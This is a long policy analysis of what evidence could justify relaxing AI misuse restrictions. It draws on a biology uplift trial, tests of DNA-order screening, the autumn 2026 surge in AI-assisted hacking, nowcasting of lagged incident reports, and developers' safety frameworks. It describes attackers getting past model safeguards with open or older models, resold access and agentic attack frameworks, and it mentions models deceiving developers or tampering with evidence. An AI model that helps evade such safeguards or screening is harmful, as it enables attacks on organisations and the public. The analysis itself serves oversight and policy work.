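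Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters off. Over eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless stand-in as the product. They got goals but no instructions, and the staff assessing their samples didn't know which group each came from.

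The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio between the groups was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. With only nine successes in total, the results are consistent with anything from AI cutting a novice's chances by about three quarters to AI multiplying them by 2.6.

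Hong and colleagues had planned for far higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed people including biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records. Their average predictions were lower, at 12% and 27%, but still too high. At the success rates Hong and colleagues observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

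The researchers got more data from partial progress. Of the people with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 recorded steps. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) This analysis deserves less weight because it was not planned in advance, but it supports the organisers' view that mid-2025 models had no very large effect.

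The trial is better evidence about those models than about their successors. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND. They looked at one task with a design stage that participants could do entirely on a computer. The original records suggested that 56 people in the AI group had got this stage right, and 12 of them later succeeded in the laboratory. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had taken a workable design into the laboratory. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore up to 41%, not 21%. Bad advice from the models explains part of the poor overall result.

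Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. This weakens the common argument that giving novices AI is safe because they lack hands-on skill. Jia, Bostock and Mak, also at SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026) that people who rely on this barrier lump together skills of very different difficulty. Someone can learn routine techniques in days with a teacher or weeks without one, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. It is also odd to count inexperience as a defence, because nobody maintains it or can strengthen it when models improve.

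The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to complete the whole process. But a real attacker might have more than eight weeks, some training, or a better model, so the trial can't be used to estimate the worst case, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge.

Repeating the trial would help, but it is slow. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the trial, and the results came out six months after the last session. In GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, a co-author recommends a new trial every six months and says the main obstacle is finding skilled staff, not money. The co-author also wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts, who may gain more from AI than novices.

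If a larger trial ruled out a substantial benefit from a current model, developers could reasonably relax the restriction for novices because they had overestimated the danger. The trial would not show that any defence works, since it would not test one.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Researchers can safely test the screening of DNA orders by trying to get past it. Laboratories buy custom DNA from companies, and someone who wanted to build a pathogen from its genetic sequence might do the same. Many companies use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences, and they check the customer if there is a match. The software works the same way regardless of which AI model, if any, the customer used.

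Screening tools do well on ordinary sequences. The US standards agency NIST sent developers a blinded set of dangerous and harmless sequences, and according to *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, every tool caught more than 95% of the dangerous ones. But AI can also redesign a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar while its shape, and possibly its function, stays the same, so a tool that passes the NIST test could still miss redesigned sequences.

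A Microsoft-led team tested on a computer whether the software that screens orders for synthetic DNA and RNA would catch harmful proteins redesigned by AI (*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, *Science*, October 2025). The researchers used openly available AI to generate about 75,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins and ran them through four screening systems. Thousands went undetected, and some systems did much worse than others. The researchers then worked with the developers on updates for ten months, after which the systems caught an average of 97% of the variants most likely to work, according to the study's preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*.

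This is good stress-test evidence because the testers used a current attack, measured the result before and after a specific change, and involved the people who could fix the problem. Its main weakness is that the testers relied on computer predictions of which variants were likely to work. Nobody made the harmful proteins, so the 3% that the tools missed may include many that would do nothing. A laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that current design tools may not be good enough to produce variants that both work and evade the updated software.

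Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, retested the four updated tools in July 2026 to see whether they could still recognise redesigned sequences that a customer had split into short pieces. Two did so reliably without further changes. A third missed too many dangerous pieces and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones, but both improved with newer versions. They concluded that the updated tools work against widely used design software, but warned that better design software would eventually defeat any tool that relies on similarity to known sequences, and that no replacement is ready. As with Firefox and Zero Energy, the result applies only to the attackers tested.

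The detailed data is private because it could help an attacker, but researchers can request access through IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva. A government could use a similar arrangement to check evidence that a company can't publish safely.

There is much less evidence on adoption. Three of the four software developers had released the update by the time the study appeared, according to Particle.news' *Microsoft-Led Study Exposes AI Biosecurity Gap as Patches Lift Detection to 97%*, and the July 2026 paper describes all four tools as updated. But these figures cover the developers of screening software, not the DNA companies that use it. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* describes adoption of screening as limited and cost as a major barrier. The UK, the US, New Zealand and the EU have proposed guidance or laws on screening, and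 one DNA supplier wrote in The Scientist that responsible companies want national standards with real consequences for firms that ignore them.

The missing figure for how much of the market screens orders matters more than another percentage point of screening accuracy. Suppose companies with 80% of the market screen their orders and catch 97% of the dangerous ones. If attackers chose suppliers at random, screening would catch about 78% of dangerous orders. But attackers don't choose at random, and screening wouldn't stop one who found a company that doesn't do it.

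A regulator could measure both the accuracy and the adoption of screening by sending companies harmless test orders that their software ought to flag. By the rule of three, if companies caught all of 300 randomly chosen test orders, the regulator could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 1% of such orders. Showing an attack rate below 1% a year would take 300 years without an attack, but a regulator could send 300 orders in a few weeks. The sample would have to include companies outside the industry's voluntary schemes, and the companies must not know which orders are tests.

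### Defences that only an outbreak would test

Disease surveillance, vaccines and protective equipment start to matter once a pathogen is spreading. No one can release a dangerous pathogen to see how they perform together, so the evidence has to come from testing each one separately.

An evaluator can test surveillance by mixing harmless marked samples into those a public health laboratory receives, then recording how many the laboratory catches and how quickly. If it catches 60 out of 60, its miss rate is probably below 5%. Speed matters at least as much. If infections double every four days, an alarm that comes 12 days earlier leaves health officials with an eighth as many cases. But this test doesn't measure whether, in a real outbreak, a doctor would notice something unusual and send a sample to the laboratory.

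A trial can show that a vaccine works against a natural strain, but an attacker might choose a disease with no vaccine or alter a pathogen so that the existing vaccine works less well. In either case, the relevant measure is how fast manufacturers can make a new one. For Covid-19, regulators first authorised a fully tested vaccine about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. A government could rehearse part of the process by sending manufacturers an unfamiliar but harmless target without warning and timing them until the first doses were ready. The rehearsal would leave out large clinical trials and the competition for supplies when every country wants doses at once.

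Protective equipment is the easiest of these defences to assess in advance. A good respirator filters particles whatever pathogen they carry, so test results remain valid when the pathogen is new. The open questions are mostly how many respirators are in stock, how many have expired, and how many staff have one that fits. If a country has a million health workers who each need two respirators a day, a stockpile of 60 million lasts 30 days. An inspector can check all of this before an outbreak, but not whether tired staff will wear the equipment properly for months.

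Governments also run exercises in which officials work through an imaginary outbreak. They are good at exposing coordination problems, such as two agencies that each think the other is in charge, a law that prevents hospitals from sharing data, or a warehouse that can't ship supplies on weekends. They do not test how a new disease spreads, whether the public will follow advice, or how well an agency works when a third of its staff are ill.

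A poor result in an exercise is more informative than a good one. An exercise is nearly always easier than a real outbreak, because it lasts a few days, the participants usually know it is coming, and nobody gets sick. An agency that fails an exercise would very probably fail in an outbreak, but one that passes might still fail. Organisers can make a pass more meaningful by letting outsiders write the scenario, giving no warning, and setting the pass mark in advance, as in a hacking test. The pass mark might require a laboratory to identify an unfamiliar sample within 48 hours and a hospital to have respirators on its wards within a day.

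Natural outbreaks test more of the system than any exercise. They happen often enough for a health agency to record the number of days between the first case and the first alarm in each outbreak, and to see whether the delay is getting shorter. But an attacker could release a pathogen in several cities at once, or choose one that doctors rarely see, so a good record with natural outbreaks would overstate how well the agency would cope with an attack.

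## Errors the cases share

Biological attacks provide the least data, because there is almost no harm to count. Developers and governments had more data in the other cases, but people can misread it in similar ways.

| Capability | Main evidence offered | What it supports | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast computers (US export limits) | Market forecasts, lists of foreign clusters | The capability was available elsewhere | What buyers did with the machines |
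| Text generation and persuasion (OpenAI) | GPT-2: quiet forums, readers' ratings. Persuasion: no figures | GPT-2: available elsewhere. Persuasion: none of the three reasons | Skilled users who don't discuss their plans in public |
| Voice cloning | Yearly fraud losses, a before-and-after study of Britain's repayment rule | Defences reduced one kind of fraud | Failed attempts, unreported losses, fraud that moved elsewhere |
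| Finding software flaws (Glasswing) | Counts of flaws found and patched | Defences improved but fell behind | Flaws nobody has found, machines nobody has patched |
| Hacking hardened targets (Astra) | Attacks on real software and simulated networks | Astra still needed safeguards | Security teams that respond to an attack |
| Hacking and biology (Fable 5) | Comparisons with weaker models, fewer blocked requests | Low marginal risk, better-aimed filters | Dangerous requests that the new filters let through |
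| Biological weapons | A laboratory trial with novices, tests of DNA screening | No very large benefit to novices from mid-2025 models, and better screening software | Attacks too rare to count, DNA suppliers that don't screen |

There is direct evidence that defences against voice fraud, software flaws and dangerous DNA orders have improved, but nobody used it to relax a restriction on AI. OpenAI and Anthropic relaxed their restrictions on other grounds, as the US government had earlier done with its restrictions on computers.

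### Why recent harm looks smaller than it is

A company may discover a break-in months after it happened, and a regulator or researcher may hear about it later still. Suppose 100 attacks happen every quarter, and victims report 40% of them in the same quarter, 80% by the end of the next, and all by the end of the one after that. Someone who charts the reported attacks by the date they happened, at the end of a quarter, will see them fall from 100 to 80 to 40 over the last three quarters, even though the number of attacks stayed the same.

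Attacks appear to have fallen by 60%, although nothing has changed. Attacks in the latest quarter would have to double to look level with the quarter before. If a developer had loosened a restriction or a government had introduced a new defence during those months, the chart would seem to show that the decision was right.

Epidemiologists have the same problem with disease reports and correct for it with a method called nowcasting. Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, describe a simple version. It uses older periods, for which nearly all the reports have arrived, to estimate what share usually arrives after each delay. Then it scales up the recent counts:

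**estimated total = reports so far ÷ share usually reported by now**

In the example, 80 ÷ 0.8 and 40 ÷ 0.4 both give 100, so the false decline disappears. To judge how far to trust an estimate, analysts repeat the calculation for past dates, using only the reports available at the time, and compare the results with the final counts. Johnson and colleagues found that the method improved on the raw figures for both German Covid-19 hospital data, which sometimes took weeks or months to settle, and British norovirus data. Most health agencies still publish uncorrected data or leave out the latest period.

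The method assumes that reporting delays stay the same. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* notes that they change when the reporting process changes or when health authorities are under more strain. A surge in attacks can cause similar strain. Suppose attacks double to 200 a quarter, and overworked victims and investigators report only 20% in the same quarter instead of the usual 40%. The analyst sees 40 reports, divides by 0.4 and gets 100, so the correction hides the whole surge. If a new law raises same-quarter reporting from 40% to 80% while attacks stay at 100, the same calculation gives 200 and shows a surge that didn't happen.

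Analysts can limit the problem by estimating delays from only the most recent data, but the smaller sample makes the estimate noisier. The correction also needs both the date of each incident and the date someone reported it, and many published series have only one. It can't recover incidents that nobody ever reports, which may be most of them, as with fraud.

### Attackers' own delay

Nowcasting estimates how many attacks have already happened. It can't account for attacks that will come only once criminals have learned to use a tool. In an invented example, a model becomes public on 1 January, attackers need six months to adopt it, attacks double from July, and reporting delays stay the same.

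| Quarter | Attacks that happened | Reported by end of September | Reported by end of December |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| April–June | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| July–September | 200 | 80 | 160 |
| October–December | 200 | – | 80 |

A review in June would find nothing, even with a perfect correction. At the end of September, the raw figures would show a decline, but the corrected figures would show the doubling. The raw figures don't show an increase until December, almost a year after the release.

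Attackers may wait to use an AI model because their existing methods still work, or because nobody has yet built the model into an easy-to-use tool. The second explanation fits the attacks of autumn 2026. Britain's cyber agency, the NCSC, traced them to "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct an AI model through an attack and were designed for authorised security testing. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC named Artex as the most prominent framework and listed five others.

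Many of the models were older ones, such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards are easy to overcome, according to Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike tracks dozens of groups that hand decisions to AI agents. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes one of Loui's cases, an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked for a way in, without explaining how to look for one. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it send its own commands to a database.

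The models had been public for some time before these attacks became common, so a quiet period after their release would have been poor evidence that defences could cope. Nobody can know in advance how long such a period will last. A developer could learn from past tools how long adoption usually takes, but a single convenient framework can enable thousands of attackers at once.

### What the summer of 2026 suggested

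In late September 2026, someone looking for evidence that defenders were coping with AI-assisted hacking could have found it. In June, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had warned that AI could transform hacking within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since the warning, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

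When the NCSC launched its annual review on 3 November, its chief executive warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but experts had not yet seen exploitation grow in line with the number of flaws found, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Three weeks later, the agency's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, so the rise had been under way for about two months when the review came out. The two statements may not describe quite the same thing, and the NCSC published no figures for either.

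Companies in Japan must report a breach of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. The country's regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, released preliminary breach counts for the first time in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a summary of recent leaks caused by unauthorised access.

| 2026 | Reports received | Reports per day | Number of people affected unknown |
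|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 11 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 15 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 10 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 57 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 197 |

Reports grew by about 9% a month between April and August. That trend implied about 280 reports for all of October, but companies filed 830 in the first 16 days.

There were earlier signs. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the regulator received 1,256 reports in the previous fiscal year, or about 105 a month, so the monthly average for April to June was already about 64% higher. The NCSC had also forecast that by 2027 AI tools would increase "the volume of attacks" on systems whose owners had not installed security fixes. That forecast, based on reasoning about what the tools would be able to do, gave better warning than the summer's counts, though one success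 doesn't show that such forecasts are reliable.

### How large the autumn rise was

The Japanese reports rose about fivefold between September and early October, but the number of attacks may not have risen that much. When a company's contractor suffers a breach, both may report it, and a single attack on a cloud provider can lead to reports from many of its customers. On 13 November attackers hit KARTE, a customer data service, and the breach affected about 2,200 companies, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each of them filed a report, that one attack would produce more reports than the 2,094 the regulator received for all attacks from 1 April to 16 October.

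The regulator's table gives the month each report arrived, not the month of the break-in. Some companies may have checked their systems because of the news in October and found intruders who had been there since the summer. If so, attacks began to rise earlier, and less abruptly, than reports did. Without the dates of the break-ins, nobody outside the regulator can apply the epidemiologists' correction.

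Information on severity arrives later still. In April, 3% of reports came from companies that did not yet know how many people were affected. In early October the share was 24%, so it was too early to compare the damage with that of previous months. The counts also leave out banks and telecoms companies that report through other ministries.

*Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms about October. Most firms reported dramatic increases in breaches, many between 30% and 100%. Cisco's incidents were more than double their 2026 average, while Booz Allen Hamilton's were 27% higher than the previous October. Sophos and Huntress saw no change. Rapid7 handled 41% more incidents, but no more severe ones. Kobie (2026) nevertheless opened *Security companies are turning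 away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* by reporting that breaches had doubled.

These firms were also running out of staff. Sygnia, an Israeli company, turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June. A firm at full capacity can't take more cases when attacks increase, so its case count understates a surge. A count of requests overstates it, because a victim whom one firm rejects will call others. That may be part of the reason why requests to Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, tripled while most firms' case counts grew much less.

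Even ransom payments may arrive late. Sygnia's chief executive described an American company that tried to pay, but the criminals replied that they were too busy and would return when they had capacity.

Even so, attacks very probably rose. The Japanese regulator, the NCSC and most of the security firms collect their data in different ways, so a flaw in one source would not explain the rise in the others. The size of the rise is much less certain, and the counts do not separate the number of attempts from the success rate. The NCSC thinks ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything it saw, which suggests that effective defences existed but many organisations had not put them in place.

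### Low harm while a restriction is in force

Low harm under a restriction is weak evidence that the restriction is unnecessary, because the restriction itself may be keeping harm low. A country that stopped vaccinating against measles because it had hardly any cases would be making this mistake.

OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-2 had no comparison group, and a year without incidents for Astra or Fable 5 would have the same weakness as evidence. A useful test compares people or places with the restriction to similar ones without it over the same period.

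A developer could separate the effect of a release from other causes of misuse by staggering it. It could lift a restriction for a randomly chosen half of its customers and keep it for the rest for another six months. Suppose confirmed misuse then rises from 20 to 32 cases per 100,000 accounts in the first group, and from 20 to 28 in the second. Something else, perhaps a new attack tool, must have raised misuse in both groups. The release would account for only 4 of the 12 extra cases per 100,000 accounts in the first group.

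None of the cases included such a test. OpenAI released each size of GPT-2 to everyone at once, and the British repayment rule took effect for every firm on the same day. Anthropic could have run one any time it loosened Fable 5's filters.

Attackers can open new accounts until one falls in the unrestricted half of the trial, which would exaggerate the effect of lifting the restriction. The developer also counts only the misuse it detects, not the harm to victims. Measuring a change in rare misuse requires very large groups. If one account in 100,000 is involved in serious misuse during the trial, the developer would need more than two million accounts in each half to have a good chance of noticing if that rate doubled. Such a trial would be reckless for a capability that could cause a pandemic. It would also be useless, because by the rule of three, a few months without a pandemic rule out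 very little.

Developers sometimes launch a product in one country months before another, which allows a comparison between the two. This works only if the harm occurs in the user's own country. Hackers can attack victims anywhere, so a country where the model is unavailable may suffer as much as one where anybody can use it. Scams in a local language would be a better subject. Countries also record harm differently, so it is safer to compare how much each country's figures changed than to compare their levels. The June suspension of Fable 5 did not allow such a comparison because Anthropic cut off users in every country. It also lasted less than three weeks, too short to expect a visible effect given the delays in adoption and reporting.

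Open models without effective safeguards offer the most useful comparison, because they already exist. If an open model can do what a restricted one can, attackers have had ample time to adopt it, and records good enough to detect harm show little of it, that is decent evidence that the restriction is unnecessary. But in autumn 2026, attackers used cheap open models to get into many organisations, so defences were not good enough against the abilities those models have.

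Restricting a similar commercial model may not prevent much harm, because attackers already have the open one. The comparison also doesn't cover stronger models such as Astra, which might do much more damage or might mostly help defenders. The NCSC said that some attackers got around the commercial restrictions by buying access through illegal resellers, so part of the autumn's harm may have come from models whose developers believed they controlled who used them.

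### Who records AI incidents

Developers can see how people use their models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish threat reports about misuse they have detected and accounts they have banned. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Such reports can describe an attacker's methods in more detail than any victim could.

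AI developers choose which misuse cases to publish, and they usually don't say how many attempts they missed or how thoroughly they looked. A rise in published cases may mean more misuse or better detection. The reports also can't cover attackers who run open models on their own machines, and these attackers seem to have been important in the autumn of 2026. If criminals moved from commercial models to open ones, developers would report less misuse even if total harm stayed the same or grew.

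Public databases collect incidents from any source, including press coverage. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025, and the OECD runs a similar monitor. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that the number of entries can increase because each use of AI has become more dangerous, more people are using it, or journalists are paying more attention. The AI Incident Database also tends to miss minor events and overrepresent high-profile ones.

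California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report collisions, and it publishes the distance they drive, so researchers can calculate a collision rate per mile. The AI Incident Database had 75 self-driving incidents between July 2014 and February 2025, and none in 57% of the months. On average, a report appeared 170 days after the event. If reports of hacking incidents took that long, the database would record them at about the time an open model matched the one the attackers had used.

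For deepfake fraud, nobody has a figure comparable to miles driven. Abraham and colleagues instead used the number of people who had bookmarked eight popular deepfake programs on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and gave older bookmarks less weight. That measures programmers' interest in the programs and may have little to do with how many criminals use them. They concluded that statistical corrections alone can't establish the level of risk, and proposed that expert panels use the data to judge whether a harm is rare, spreading or under control.

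Weak evidence can gain authority when it is reported elsewhere. For example, the AI Incident Database published an informal blog post that described deepfake fraud as a default business model. Four days later, a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study".

Governments have begun to require incident reports. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These include incidents that cause death, serious harm to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

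California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The category covers only harm from a catastrophic risk and certain cases of stolen models, loss of control or a model deceiving its developer. A thousand AI-assisted thefts of $100,000 each would cost victims $100 million, but each theft would fall far below the law's billion-dollar threshold. From 2027, the state will publish only anonymised annual summaries, so outsiders won't be able to examine individual cases.

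Both laws put the reporting duty on the developer, who may never learn that its model played a part. On 29 October 2026 hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, far more than SB 53's threshold. If an AI model had carried out such a theft, its developer would have to connect its own logs to the crime before it had anything to report, and the developer of an open model may have no logs.

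Japan's rule requires the company that holds the data to report a breach, but that company rarely knows which tool the attacker used. The regulator's published counts therefore don't separate AI-assisted attacks from others. Investigators could link some harm to particular models if breach reports asked for the attacker's internet addresses and recovered files, and if there were a legal way to compare them with developers' logs.

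## Who must prove what, and to what standard

When the evidence is this patchy, a decision about a restriction often depends on which side has the burden of proof. If neither side can produce enough evidence, the restriction stays in place if the developer had to prove it unnecessary, and ends if its supporters had to prove it was still needed.

### Where the burden could fall

Under the cautious rule, a developer must show that its defences suffice before it loosens any restriction. The developer has the model, the usage logs and the test results, and it profits from the change, so it is well placed to pay for the evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues, more generally, that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The evidence should come first because some mistakes are permanent, since nobody can recall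 published weights, and because reports of harm arrive late, so a bad decision can look like a good one for months.

A developer may be unable to meet this standard however good the defences are. Nobody can show from the historical record that biological attacks will happen less than once a century. Developers also lack much of the evidence about defences. Anthropic can count the requests its filters block, but hospitals and banks, not Anthropic, know whether they have installed their patches. If nobody can meet the standard, the restriction stays in place permanently, even after free models can do the same thing.

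The opposite rule would require whoever restricts a capability to show that the danger continues. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best case for it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), although their essay is about policy in general. They argue that governments can't stop a technology from spreading as it gets cheaper, and that trying to do so leaves it in the hands of a few companies, so a single leak or bypass would expose an unprepared society. They add that a model asked for a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from phishing, so protection works better further along, for instance in email filters. They would therefore focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, which helps even if forecasts about AI are wrong.

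The attacks of autumn 2026 support part of this argument. Many relied on open models, so faster patching would probably have helped more than stricter filters on commercial models. Restrictions also hinder the security workers who do the patching.

But if a restriction prevents attacks, its supporters won't have the evidence they would need to justify keeping it. For pandemics, only an attack would conclusively prove that the danger continues. The objection that restrictions hamper defenders is also weaker when a developer gives vetted professionals looser access, as OpenAI does with Astra.

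A compromise is to let the burden vary with how severe the harm could be and whether anyone could undo it. The reasoning fits in one line:

**lift the restriction if: chance that defences fail × extra yearly harm if they do < yearly cost of the restriction**

Suppose a restriction costs honest users $20 million a year. If failed defences would lead to $200 million of extra harm a year, lifting the restriction is worthwhile as long as the chance of failure is below 10%. If they would lead to $20 billion, the chance has to be below 0.1%, and hardly any test could establish that. In the first case, the limit would rise to about 31% if the developer could notice the failure and restore the restriction after three months, even allowing for the benefits that users would lose for the rest of the year. But reporting lags make it doubtful that the developer would notice that quickly.

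Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a version of this rule. It calls for a "strong argument" at every threshold, with a higher standard as the danger grows. For example, once AI systems can automate research, developers should meet "very high evidentiary standards", partly because the systems themselves might have tampered with the evidence. The weakness of a sliding standard is that somebody has to estimate the harm first. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework by deciding that it did not meet the definition of severe harm, so the framework no longer required any proof about defences against it.

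Restrictions could also lapse on a fixed date unless their supporters renew them with new evidence. This would stop a restriction from staying in place out of habit, which is a risk when open models catch up within months, because a yearly review could come after the restriction had stopped achieving anything. But an expiry date has the same flaw as any rule that requires proof of danger. If a restriction had prevented harm, its supporters would have little new evidence of danger, and it would lapse.

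It would often be better to put the expiry date on the loosening of a safeguard. A developer could relax a filter for 90 days, after which the old filter would return unless the developer had published what happened. This would put the burden of proof on the side that benefits from the looser filter. It can't be done with open weights.

### What company rules allow

The most specific written rule on loosening is in OpenAI's 2025 framework. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements on these conditions:

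- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

This clause applies when a rival's release has raised the risk that everyone already faces, not when defences have improved.

The conditions are also weaker than they look. Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model, so almost any filter on a commercial model would count as more protective. The word "meaningfully" also has no numerical threshold. Ten successive adjustments that each raised overall risk by a seemingly negligible 5% would raise it by 63% in total. Requiring public acknowledgement is more useful, because critics then know there is something to check. But OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group already considers the risk from rivals'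 models when it judges whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, so marginal risk can influence a release without any acknowledgement.

OpenAI does have a default for when it is uncertain whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its governance framework of May 2026 says the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had. It did this with Astra in August. Neither document has a matching rule for deciding that a model is no longer above the threshold.

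The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the 2025 version isn't much of a commitment because it sets no level of assurance for safeguards. OpenAI has since begun to rewrite the framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. The changes it described cover monitoring, alignment and security inside the company, but not defences outside it.

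Anthropic's policy sets no test for loosening its own requirements. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Anthropic then publishes the new text and a list of differences by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't have to publish evidence for the changes.

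Anthropic made a clear case of raising a threshold in October 2024. It downgraded its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help, so that reaching it would lead to more testing instead of stricter protection. The company said it no longer thought such abilities, at the level it had first considered, needed its stricter standard. In other words, it had overestimated the danger. It did not say that anyone had become better at containing such a model.

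For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep its protections "equally or more robust" over time. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that this holds whatever competitors do. Read literally, the promise would stop Anthropic from weakening these protections even if vaccines and DNA screening became excellent. It didn't prevent Anthropic from narrowing its biology filter in August 2026, because Anthropic presented the change as better targeting. The policy has no threshold for hacking, so it sets no such minimum for protections against hacking.

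Anthropic also has rules for arguing from marginal risk. If industry-wide risk is high and the company relies partly on that argument to justify going ahead, it must publish a comparison with competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic does not promise to stay more protective than the rival in question.

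Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that Anthropic had dropped its promise not to release potentially unsafe models if someone else did so first. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, giving personal views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied in effect that the promise had never been absolute. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions of the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Both are right, which shows how little a voluntary threshold binds a company that can rewrite it.

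Google DeepMind and Meta gave only general grounds for revising their 2025 frameworks, which they expected to update as they learned more about the risks and benefits of their models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found similar wording in its early comparison of company policies that lets developers update their policies as they understand the risks better and improve their tests.

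Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists better outside defences as a reason to loosen safeguards, and neither specifies what evidence would show the improvement. Google DeepMind's focus on expected harm leaves room to argue for loosening because defences have improved. Z.AI's framework comes closest to recognising this reason, because it counts societal resilience when setting the safety margin for an open release. Under Anthropic's policy, the company should make a strong attempt not to increase risk significantly when it changes the protections described in a published risk report. Data on better defences could help show that risk had not risen significantly, but Anthropic usually reports such changes in the next risk report, three to six months later.

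A standard also needs a number, or at least a condition that someone can check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment, scored twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Several companies also measured risk relative to competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry.

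The assessment measured what companies had written, not how well they behaved, and scoring involved judgment. Its finding about thresholds still matters because a company that hasn't said how much risk is acceptable can call almost any evidence sufficient.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in 2027, also requires a yearly review and publication of material changes. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories assess their frameworks at least every 12 months, keep a record of what they changed and why, and send updates to the European Commission's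 AI Office within five business days.

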